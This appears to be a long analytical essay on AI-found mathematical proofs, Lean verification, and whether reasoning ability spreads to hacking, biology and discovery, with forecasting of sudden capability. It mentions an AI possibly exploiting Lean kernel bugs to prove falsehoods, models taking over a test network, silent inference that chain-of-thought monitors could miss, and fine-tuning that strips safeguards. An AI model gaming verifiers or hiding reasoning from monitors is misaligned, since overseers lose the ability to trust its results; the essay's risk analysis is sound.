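On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Other counts differ, and Aaronson (2026) wrote of 372 results in *The Mathocalypse*. He noted that only some had Lean proofs and that people had understood almost none of them. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations in a system, finding values that satisfy just 1% can be intractable. She found OpenAI's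 paper on it so badly written that she could not read it without an AI's help. After studying it for several weeks with other specialists, she was ready to lecture on the main new idea. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts also worked through a second result from that autumn, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis.

The physicist Matt Strassler was less impressed with the release as a whole. In a post collected by the blog aggregator Planet Musings (2026), he called most of the papers long, technical and apparently useless, since there were too few experts to verify and simplify them. That is a fair complaint about their value to mathematics, but a weak objection to treating them as evidence of reasoning, because finding a correct proof takes ability even if nobody can read it.

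The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Their average spacing has been known since 1896, and the hypothesis tightly limits how far the count of primes can stray from what that average predicts. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis and of a broader version, the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. He had found the proof with an internal version of the company's model Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, and he published no full version for human readers. The proof came sooner than many mathematicians had expected. Terence Tao of UCLA had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

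According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The result is therefore good evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but weaker evidence of what the model could do for someone who did not know which approach to take.

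Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP are different. The problem concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the better-known determinant is ad − bc. Fast methods exist for calculating the determinant of a large grid, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no fast method can calculate the permanent using only addition and multiplication.

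Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) operations for an n × n grid. Ignoring constants, that equals n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). This exponent grows with n, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but with natural logarithms it passes n³ only when n is above about 500 billion. OpenAI proved a somewhat weaker bound with techniques that Aaronson thought looked similar.

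Experts disagreed about what might follow. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge said the result went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had, while Varun Kanade of Oxford said the P versus NP problem would still need new methods. But Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), written a day after his first post, said he now felt a proof that P and NP differ was not far away. He also expected some of the new algorithms to break encryption now in use.

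People outside the companies have also obtained new results. Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a faster method for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects all the points in a network, a problem that Moshkovitz once spent about two years on. They said that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas and that they then verified and simplified the argument.

Some of these proofs may be new combinations of known methods. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes one that begins where his 2016 paper stopped and overcomes the limits of his strategy. He thinks specialists in neighbouring fields probably already knew the techniques it uses, at least collectively. About a month earlier, he had tried GPT-5.5 on the same problem without much success.

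### What a proof in Lean guarantees

A Lean proof spells out every definition and inference. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. If the kernel is sound and accepts the proof, the stated theorem follows from the axioms, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. This is a stronger guarantee than ordinary peer review, where a referee may miss a gap in a long proof.

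But Lean can't check whether the stated theorem is the one people care about. Someone could define "prime number" wrongly and then give a valid proof about the wrong numbers. A proof can also rely on an extra axiom that assumes the difficult part. In April 2025, *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Logan, 2025) announced a formal proof that compiled fully and contained no steps marked as unfinished, but Logan later called it a sketch.

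The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much better supported. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, wrote a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. Checkers could therefore compare Alpöge's theorem with a statement that people had written before his proof existed. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified both the statement and the proof a day after the release.

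The number theorist Michael Rubinstein also ran his own checks with help from Claude Code, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 modules compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors. On 25 November a group including colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a hundredth of the original length, that passed checks by six kernels.

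Checking a proof with several kernels is useful because any one of them may have a bug. Earlier bugs in Lean allowed people to prove that 0 = 1. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) thinks that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such bugs to prove something false, although he sees no sign of it in this case. He adds that several AI results have had to be retracted so far, but none that had a Lean proof.

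The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows a more ordinary problem, which is that a formal proof may not match the written result. The hypothesis states, roughly, that certain logical puzzles can't be solved much faster than by trying a vast number of combinations. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's formal proof, written in Lean, covers a weaker theorem than the company announced. Novaknown is a little-known outlet, and Aaronson dismisses small mismatches between formal and written proofs as trivial. But the article quotes Anthropic's paper, which states that AI models, "not a mechanical check", compared the formal proof with the printed one. Copies of one model may miss the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent reviewers.

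Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't explain it. Anthropic released its proof about VP and VNP with documentation stating that "no human mathematician has checked the proof", according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Rubinstein's draft guide to the Riemann proof is 265 pages, and it still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it takes from the Lean version or leaves for later. People can therefore know that a result is true well before they understand why, or what else the same method could do.

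These successes are in mathematics, the field where results are easiest to check. A computer can accept or reject a proof in hours, which also makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning. A computer can't check a new theory of how a virus spreads in this way. Strassler makes the same point about physics, where an AI could invent seven theories of quantum gravity but only experiment could show which of them describes our universe.

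### Does reasoning raise other dangerous skills?

One way to test whether better reasoning improves other dangerous skills is to check whether models that do well on general tests also do well on tests of those skills.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the scores of dozens of models on ordinary tests into a single measure of general capability and compared it with scores on tests used in safety research. More capable models generally did better on a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. This is useful evidence that hazardous knowledge increases with general ability, but it is weak evidence about reasoning, because a model can answer many such questions from memory. The comparison also covers models that are now more than two years old.

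Even a strong correlation of this kind can be weak evidence that one skill causes the other, because the computing power used in training may improve both. Suppose, for illustration, that reasoning scores and hacking scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with computing power and of 0.85 with each other. After allowing for computing power, the correlation between the two scores falls to (0.85 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²), or about 0.21.

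Newer evidence about hacking is more direct. The time horizons that AISI measures for hacking and METR measures for software engineering have grown at similar rates. Astra, which set the records on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, also became OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The most telling evidence is that the two Astra models used abduction, forming and testing hypotheses, to take over the Zero Energy network.

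A better test would compare a model before and after reasoning training, with everything else unchanged. The closest public comparison is in OpenAI's 2024 system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. GPT-4o solved 19% of high-school-level capture-the-flag hacking puzzles and 1% of professional-level ones, while the reasoning model o1 solved 46% and 13%. The two models scored about the same on persuasive writing. However, they differed in more than their reasoning training, and OpenAI did not run the hacking tests in exactly the same way for both, so the figures suggest an effect but don't establish its size.

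The results for persuasion agree with the later experiments, in which extended reasoning showed no clear benefit. For weapons, reasoning should help design a protocol or explain a failed experiment, but it can't replace laboratory skill or missing materials.

There is good evidence that reasoning improves hacking, where a system can form an idea, try it and see at once whether it worked, but the claim that reasoning raises every other dangerous skill is too strong. ADeLe suggests a way to test that claim more widely. An assessor could score hazardous tasks by how much reasoning each demands, then check whether models fail mainly on the tasks that demand the most.

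### Red cars, blue cars and narrow experts

Some writers argue that other skills depend on abstract reasoning more than any test could show. If Anyone Builds It's *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* argues that nobody should be surprised when an AI trained to be very good at driving red cars can also drive blue ones. The article's main example is an AI that only talks, but is persuasive enough to win over politicians worldwide. It would have to predict how people react and plan a route to an unlikely outcome. Developers train such abilities into a model without designing them piece by piece, so they can't ensure that the model uses them only for conversation.

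The article also considers an AI that produces only mathematical proofs, which a trusted program then checks. This would limit what the system could do, but according to the article it may not help, because nobody has found a theorem whose proof would stop another developer from building a dangerous AI. To have an important effect, the system or its users would probably have to do more than prove theorems.

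The strength of the analogy depends on how alike the two skills are. Someone who can drive a red car can drive a blue one because the cars differ only in paint. Proving theorems and finding software flaws are similar in that both require long chains of exact reasoning and mistakes show up quickly. Winning a frightened person's trust is less similar. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, drew the opposite conclusion from the proof. He said the Riemann hypothesis was the result people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

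The uneven results for hacking and persuasion fit neither view completely, but they favour the red-car argument when applied to the general language models that companies now sell. A developer who claims that such a model can reason brilliantly about mathematics but can't hack should have to show this by testing the model with strong elicitation and without its usual safeguards.

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an AI with narrow expertise could cause a disaster. A malicious expert who wants a new biological weapon needs a model with powerful biological abilities, and it doesn't matter whether that model can write a poem or plan a holiday. It predicts that the first large-scale harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere, because AI progress has been uneven so far. Strassler considers specialised systems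 somewhat less dangerous than general ones, except for any that can also command a robot army or shut down banks.

The two arguments are compatible, since the first is about whether a developer can keep a general system's skills apart and the second is about whether a disaster requires a general system. In practice, they differ over what to test. An assessor persuaded only by the first might be reassured by a low score for general reasoning. That would be a mistake with a model trained on genetic sequences, which might be unable to solve any ARC-AGI puzzles but could still help an expert design a more dangerous virus.

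## How much can be discovered from data that already exists

The harm that a strong reasoner could do depends partly on how many important conclusions follow from published data but haven't been drawn yet. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found one in medicine by reading two sets of papers that did not cite each other. One set dealt with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold or stress narrows the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes until the skin turns pale and numb. The other dealt with the effects of eating fish oil.

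No paper in either set proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's. Swanson got there in three steps:

1. Papers on Raynaud's reported that patients tended to have thick blood, platelets that clumped together easily, and blood vessels that narrowed too readily.
2. Papers on fish oil reported that it made blood thinner, platelets less likely to clump, and blood vessels less likely to narrow.
3. If those abnormalities help to cause the attacks, fish oil should relieve them.

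The general pattern is that A affects B and B affects C, so A may affect C. Searching for such links, usually with software, has since become a small field called literature-based discovery. Swanson later linked magnesium with migraine.

The third step is a guess at a cause, so it could have been wrong. Thick blood might be a result of the disease rather than its cause, or fish oil might thin it too little to matter. A trial described in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) randomly assigned 32 patients to take fish oil or olive oil. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying cause, but not for those whose Raynaud's came from another disease. Swanson's idea therefore held for only one of the two groups, and he could not have learned which one from the papers he read.

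Nobody knows how many such links remain undiscovered, but there are far more pairs of findings than people could check. Suppose 1,000 substances are compared with 1,000 diseases, and 100 of the million pairs are real treatments that nobody has noticed. A reader who spots 90 of them but wrongly accepts 1% of the other pairs ends up with about 10,090 candidates, fewer than one in a hundred of which work. If the reader wrongly accepts only 0.01%, there are about 190 candidates, and nearly half of them work. Finding out which ones work still takes trials, but only about a fiftieth as many.

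### Inference from scattered training data

Swanson had the papers in front of him, but a language model may be able to combine facts from separate training documents even when none of them is in the prompt. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could work out a fact that no single training document contained.

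The researchers took GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained on general text, and trained it further on statements about a place called "City 50337". The statements gave only its distance and direction from known cities, such as 16,900 km from Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but no training example said so. The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, without including any distances in the prompt or letting it write out any reasoning.

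The hidden city's location can be worked out from its distances to known cities. One distance places it on a circle around a known city. A second distance gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third normally shows which point is right. The researchers made this harder by adding errors to the distances and using only known cities at least 2,000 km away. They trained ten models on five hidden cities, with 5,045 examples for each city.

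On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time. They could also use the hidden fact. When asked to pick a food that people eat in the unknown city, with wrong answers taken from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. To do that, a model has to work out the country from the distances and then identify a food eaten there.

In another test, the models saw only the inputs and outputs of unnamed mathematical functions, such as 19 going in and 6 coming out. Afterwards they could write a definition for most of the simple functions, such as "divide by three and round down" for this one. A third test used coins. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, so no single example could reveal the answer. The models were often wrong about the exact bias, but the researchers could use the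 models' probabilities to identify which coin they had seen in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and all eight with GPT-4.

The models struggled with more complicated functions and did poorly, though better than chance, when the data came from a mixture of two unnamed functions. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of that generation were unlikely to make such inferences about dangerous subjects, which would require much more complex reasoning. Their data were also unusually clean, whereas in ordinary training data the clues to a hazardous fact would be scattered among millions of irrelevant documents.

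But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both, and both models are now old. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained the newer GPT-4o on examples of choices in which the answer was always the riskier option. The data never described this pattern, yet the model's later answers described it as a risk-taker. A model may, however, be able to infer a fact about its own behaviour more easily than a fact about chemistry.

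To make these inferences, a current reasoning model can recall the relevant facts, write them down and combine them step by step, so tests that forbid written reasoning probably underestimate what it could work out. Silent inference is still worrying because people who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought could miss a conclusion that it never writes down.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

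The obvious way to keep a model from learning something is to delete it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological threats. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), and for some of them used automatic filters to remove hazardous documents from the data. The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous subjects and did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated ones.

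The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, which easily removes most safeguards that developers add after training. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. The researchers measured this resistance as more than ten times that of existing safeguards added after training.

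However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information from the prompt or a search tool. Filtering therefore protects much less against a user who can find the right papers than against one who has only the model. An AI agent with a web browser can find those papers itself.

The hidden city suggests a second weakness of filtering. A filter that deleted every document naming Paris would have left all the distances. In biology, the equivalent would be standard laboratory protocols and published measurements, which medical researchers need. In 1985, nobody had written a document linking fish oil to Raynaud's, so a censor who wanted to hide the link would have had to remove the research on blood and platelets that the conclusion depended on.

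How serious this is depends on what the model has to infer. A single fact that many documents hint at, such as the name of a city, is hard to hide from a good reasoner. A long practical procedure is easier to hide, because the model has to reconstruct every step and, as in AISI's 32-step network, small chances of error add up. For the same reason, the protection could weaken quickly if models became slightly more reliable at each step.

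*Deep Ignorance* tested small models, so it doesn't show how much a far larger model could reconstruct from the data left after filtering. Filtering still seems worthwhile for open-weight models, which have few other lasting safeguards. But it works from a list of known dangers, so it can't remove the premises of a dangerous conclusion that nobody has drawn yet.

### The limits of thought without experiment

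In the short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky gave an extreme answer to how much further a much better reasoner could go. In a world where people as gifted as Einstein are common, the stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern that carries information. The first message takes about a month and a half and contains 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. People study it and later messages for decades, work out much of the physics of the senders' universe, and eventually understand the senders well enough to trick them.

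Yudkowsky argues that humans use only a tiny fraction of the information in what they observe. He claims that a superintelligent system watching a falling apple through a webcam would, by the third frame, be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

He accepts that one bit of evidence, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Suppose a town's water system has 1,024 valves and one of them leaks. An engineer who can shut any half of the valves and see whether the leak stops will need ten tests, because 2^10 = 1,024. If each test gives the wrong result 10% of the time, it supplies only about 0.53 bits, and the engineer will need about 19 tests even with the best possible plan.

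Now suppose that two of the valves share a single control, so every test shuts both or neither. Call the theory that the first one leaks H₁ and the theory that the second one leaks H₂. By Bayes' rule, after some evidence E,

odds of H₁ against H₂ = (odds before the evidence) × P(E given H₁) / P(E given H₂).

Both theories predict every test result equally well, so the fraction is always 1 and the odds never change. The engineer could run a million tests, or think about the results for a century, without learning which valve leaks. A clever engineer would realise this sooner, but somebody would still have to go and look at the valves.

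The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues that the falling apple presents the same problem. Three frames might show that the apple accelerates downwards, but they can't show that masses attract one another, because the ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Two apples falling side by side wouldn't help, because the gravitational pull between them is a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times as much. Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts when he measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s.

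At the end of the post, titotal admits that its pictures of an apple and some grass were generated by a computer program whose code includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A system that deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they show.

The dispute is partly about what Yudkowsky meant. Titotal interprets him as saying that the system would give general relativity a fairly high probability, which is a stronger claim than saying it would think of the theory. Defenders of the stronger claim reply that general relativity fits into a short computer program, and that few programs so short would match a video. But a program for constant downward acceleration is even shorter and matches the apple's fall just as well. A preference for simple theories helps a reasoner decide which theory to favor, but it doesn't show whether that theory is correct.

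Yudkowsky's own story supports the critics on this point. After the first message, two rival theories remain despite years of study by a civilisation's best minds. One fails only when the second message brings new data ten years later.

Computing power also limits what can be discovered from existing data. Yudkowsky's standard of perfect reasoning is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer could represent and gives more weight to simpler ones. He notes that it would take infinite computing power, and he would bet that nobody will ever come close to the ideal. Even a search restricted to one-kilobyte programs would cover 2^8000 possibilities, a number with more than 2,400 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Any real system has to ignore nearly all the possibilities and rely on shortcuts, which may miss the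 right answer.

Titotal is right about the apple, but the example is a poor model of the AI systems that people are building. A language model starts with the written results of centuries of experiments, including Cavendish's, and titotal grants that a real system would be far less constrained than the one in the example. Such a system can make progress wherever people have taken the necessary measurements but nobody has put them together. It can't determine which of two theories is correct when both fit every measurement so far, though it might still be better than people at finding an experiment that would distinguish them.

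*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) suggests measuring this ability by giving a system only what people knew before a great discovery, then seeing whether it arrives at the same insight. This would be much more informative than asking today's models about relativity, which they have read about thousands of times. The hard part would be keeping every later hint out of the training data, since *Connecting the Dots* suggests that a model might piece the answer together from hints nobody noticed.

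### Which fields need experiments most

The need for experiments varies a great deal between fields. The table lists four, starting with the one that depends on them least.

| Field | How someone tests an idea | What remains uncertain without a test in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer checks the proof | Nothing, if the theorem is stated correctly |
| Software | Run the program, or a copy of it | How the real target is set up and defended |
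| Molecular design | Predict by computer, then make the molecule and measure it | Whether anyone can make it, and whether it behaves as predicted |
| Laboratory biology | Grow and handle living material | How the organism responds, and whether the person can do the work |

Mathematics needs no new measurements, which helps explain why AI systems settled so many open mathematical problems in 2026. Software does need experiments, but a model can run thousands of them on a copy of the target, entirely on a computer. The models that took over the Zero Energy network worked this way. A breakthrough that depends only on mathematics and code could arrive with very little warning, because nobody would have to order equipment or build a laboratory first.

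A computer can propose far more molecules than anyone could make. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how two of the company's models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets, with little human help after the first instructions. Overall, more than 20% of the designs worked. The success rate for individual targets ranged from zero to 90%, and making more designs of the same kind won't help where the rate is zero.

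In a 2022 experiment, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at an American drug-discovery company tested how the same kind of ability could be misused. Their software designed new medicines and avoided molecules it predicted to be toxic. They made it seek toxicity instead, and in less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons that were not in the training data.

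Those known weapons are the most telling part of the result because their toxicity was already established, which confirms that the software was right about them. The researchers made none of the molecules, so most of the 40,000 were untested predictions, and many may have been harmless or impossible to produce. The software was also a narrow system that could not hold a conversation or solve an abstract puzzle. Anyone who wanted to use its suggestions would still have needed materials, equipment and trained chemists, so the experiment is better evidence that software can easily generate dangerous ideas than that people can easily carry them out.

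### The disputed enzyme discovery

Biology has enormous public databases of DNA that nobody has read closely. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery in them. Scientists first noticed CRISPR as an odd series of repeats in bacterial DNA. It is part of a bacterial immune system that they later turned into a tool for editing genes.

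The company asked Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, according to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026). They picked out about 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a long, regular series of repeats beside the gene for an enzyme found in viruses that infect bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the scientific literature.

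In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why others could have missed such a pattern. Ordinary software sorts sequences by features a programmer chose in advance, so it misses oddities the programmer didn't anticipate. A human expert may notice them but can't look through billions of sequences. If agents can notice oddities at that scale, existing data may hold many more discoveries than the slow pace of expert reading suggests.

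How much Claude discovered is less clear. Scientists already knew of the enzyme, as Goel notes, but the arrangement around it was new. Anthropic's laboratory showed that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNA molecules, but the company doesn't know what the system does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but preliminary and pointed out that they do not demonstrate gene editing. The results also had not been peer reviewed.

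A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". He had worked on the system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic denies that its result came from his work.

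The dispute matters to an assessor because a model that had picked up the pattern from Mestre's conversations would have been recalling it rather than discovering it. In Yoon and colleagues' records, the agent examined the raw DNA and recognised the unusual repeats, and they traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. That is decent evidence that the agent saw the pattern for itself, but it comes from the company whose claim is in question. Earlier exposure could also still have made the model more likely to find the pattern interesting. Outsiders would need access to the training data to settle this.

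Even if Mestre found the pattern first, his work confirms that it existed. As in Swanson's case, reading led the researchers to a promising idea, but learning what the system does will take experiments.

### When the obstacle is laboratory work

In the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks. A random half could use AI models as well as the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

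Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a 6-point improvement would have nearly doubled the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, which suggests that the models helped a little with parts of the work without helping many people finish it.

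The mid-2025 models in the trial were much weaker than those of late 2026. A newer model might be better at explaining why an experiment failed, perhaps from a photograph, and might help novices succeed more often. It still couldn't do the pipetting for them or notice a contaminated dish they didn't mention. Nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so a developer who cites this one as evidence that a new model is safe is relying on results from older models.

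The trial also didn't include experienced biologists, who already have the manual skills. Their main difficulty may be deciding which of a hundred possible experiments is worth six months of work. A model that reasons well about existing data could help them decide, even if it didn't help a beginner. Well-funded teams could also hire technicians or use automated laboratories for the physical work, so a low success rate among novices is weak evidence about what such teams could achieve.

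## Forecasting breakthroughs and why forecasts miss

Existing data may hold many undiscovered results, but an assessor can't use that to predict when someone will find one. In mathematics, where AI systems don't need a laboratory, the results of autumn 2026 came years earlier than most forecasters expected.

Forecasts of discoveries can miss in three ways. People may know the problem but not when it will be solved, as with the Riemann hypothesis, which Terence Tao had speculated might be solved around 2050. They may expect a famous problem to be solved soon without knowing which one. Or they may not know what a solution will make possible. The third is the most serious for an assessor, because knowing when a discovery will happen doesn't help much if the assessor can't tell what to protect.

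### What fission made possible

Nuclear fission shows how badly experts can misjudge consequences. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to think so, because physicists of the time fired particles at atoms, and so few particles hit a nucleus that the equipment used far more energy than the reactions released. But he wrongly assumed that later methods would have the same limit. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read a report of the speech and realised that the limit would disappear if each reaction released particles that set off more reactions, though he did not know of an element that would do this.

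In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Enrico Fermi had split uranium in 1934 without recognising it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but few people took notice. A better reasoner might have inferred fission from Fermi's results four years earlier, although confirming it would still have taken careful chemistry.

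Even then, physicists disagreed about whether fission made a bomb feasible. Niels Bohr worked out in 1939 that only a rare form of uranium split easily, and he doubted that anyone could separate enough of it for a bomb. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about a kilogram might be enough. Their figure was much too low, but it led the British government to investigate a bomb seriously. The United States tested one in July 1945, less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech.

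Frisch and Peierls changed the outlook for an atomic bomb with a short calculation, but building one took years of huge industrial effort. People would have much less time to work out the consequences of a discovery that needed only software.

### Sudden abilities in language models

In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued over whether anyone could predict what a larger language model would be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) reported that some abilities were absent from small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. On certain tasks, models did no better than random guessing until they reached a certain scale, and then did much better. If most abilities arrived this way, testing a small model would give little warning of what a larger one could do.

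Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that all-or-nothing scores can jump while the probability the model gives to each correct piece of text rises smoothly. The reason is the same as in AISI's 32-step network, where a small gain at each step greatly raised the chance of finishing.

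This explains many of the jumps, but perhaps not all of them. Wei and colleagues had already tried giving partial credit on three tasks, and the jumps remained. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, also object that a smooth measure can improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions. For example, the Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a model gives and the right answers, so lower is better. On a test with four options per question, each right equally often, a model that always puts 100% on the first option averages 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores half that, 0.75, even though it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

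Du and colleagues prefer to compare models by their loss, the logarithm of perplexity. They found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until the loss falls below a certain point, even with continuous measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes another explanation, from Lu and colleagues, who attribute the apparent jumps to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt.

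A smooth measure is useful to an assessor only if someone knows which level of it corresponds to real danger. For example, a steady rise in a model's partial scores on hacking tests does not help protect a hospital unless someone knows the score at which the model could break into its network.

Newer methods predict general ability fairly well. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that this score has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. They estimate a slope of 6.5, so ten times as much computing power adds about 15 points (6.5 × ln 10). ADeLe, which profiles tasks by what they demand, can predict whether a model will succeed at a task it hasn't tried.

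But these methods depend on knowing how hard a task is, and nobody knows how hard an open problem is until somebody solves it. The forecasts can also be wrong about familiar kinds of task. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were better at hacking than AISI's trend predicted, and the institute wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

### Steady progress and sudden results

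Even a perfect forecast of general ability could leave people unprepared. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with chess. According to the post, programs improved by 50 Elo points a year for 40 years, yet a grandmaster who expected to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% ten years later.

Elo ratings can be used to check this. A player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the player's lead in points. An expected score of 90% requires a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 9, or about 382 points. To fall to 10%, the grandmaster must go from 382 points ahead to 382 behind, a change of about 763 points. At 50 points a year, that takes just over 15 years rather than ten. After ten years, the grandmaster would be 118 points behind and would still have an expected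 score of about 34%.

The real ratings rose slightly less regularly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump worth ten or more years of normal progress between 1984 and 2018, but did find one worth four years in 2008, when testers introduced faster hardware and a much stronger program at about the same time. Adding four years of progress to the decade would lower the grandmaster's score to about 14%, which would make the post's claim nearly correct. It is also unclear exactly when computers overtook people. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports that the highest machine rating did not pass the highest human rating until 2006.

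The post is right about the main point. Nearly all of the grandmaster's decline would happen in about 15 of the 40 years of steady improvement. Someone who watched only the results would see little change followed by a collapse.

Chess may exaggerate how sudden discovery would be, because the grandmaster is a single opponent with a fixed rating. A steadily improving system will solve open problems one at a time over many years if they differ widely in difficulty, but will solve many at around the same time if they are about equally hard for it. The mathematical results of 2026 look more like the second case, though this may be partly because AI companies had started to spend heavily on famous problems.

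In chess, the outcome can be predictable even when the moves leading to it aren't. Anyone can predict that a modern program will beat a grandmaster, but someone who could predict its moves could play as well as the program. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said that reasoning would make AI far less predictable (Dastin 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). If he is right, forecasters may predict the general trend well and still fail to foresee any particular discovery.

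### Forecasts compared with outcomes

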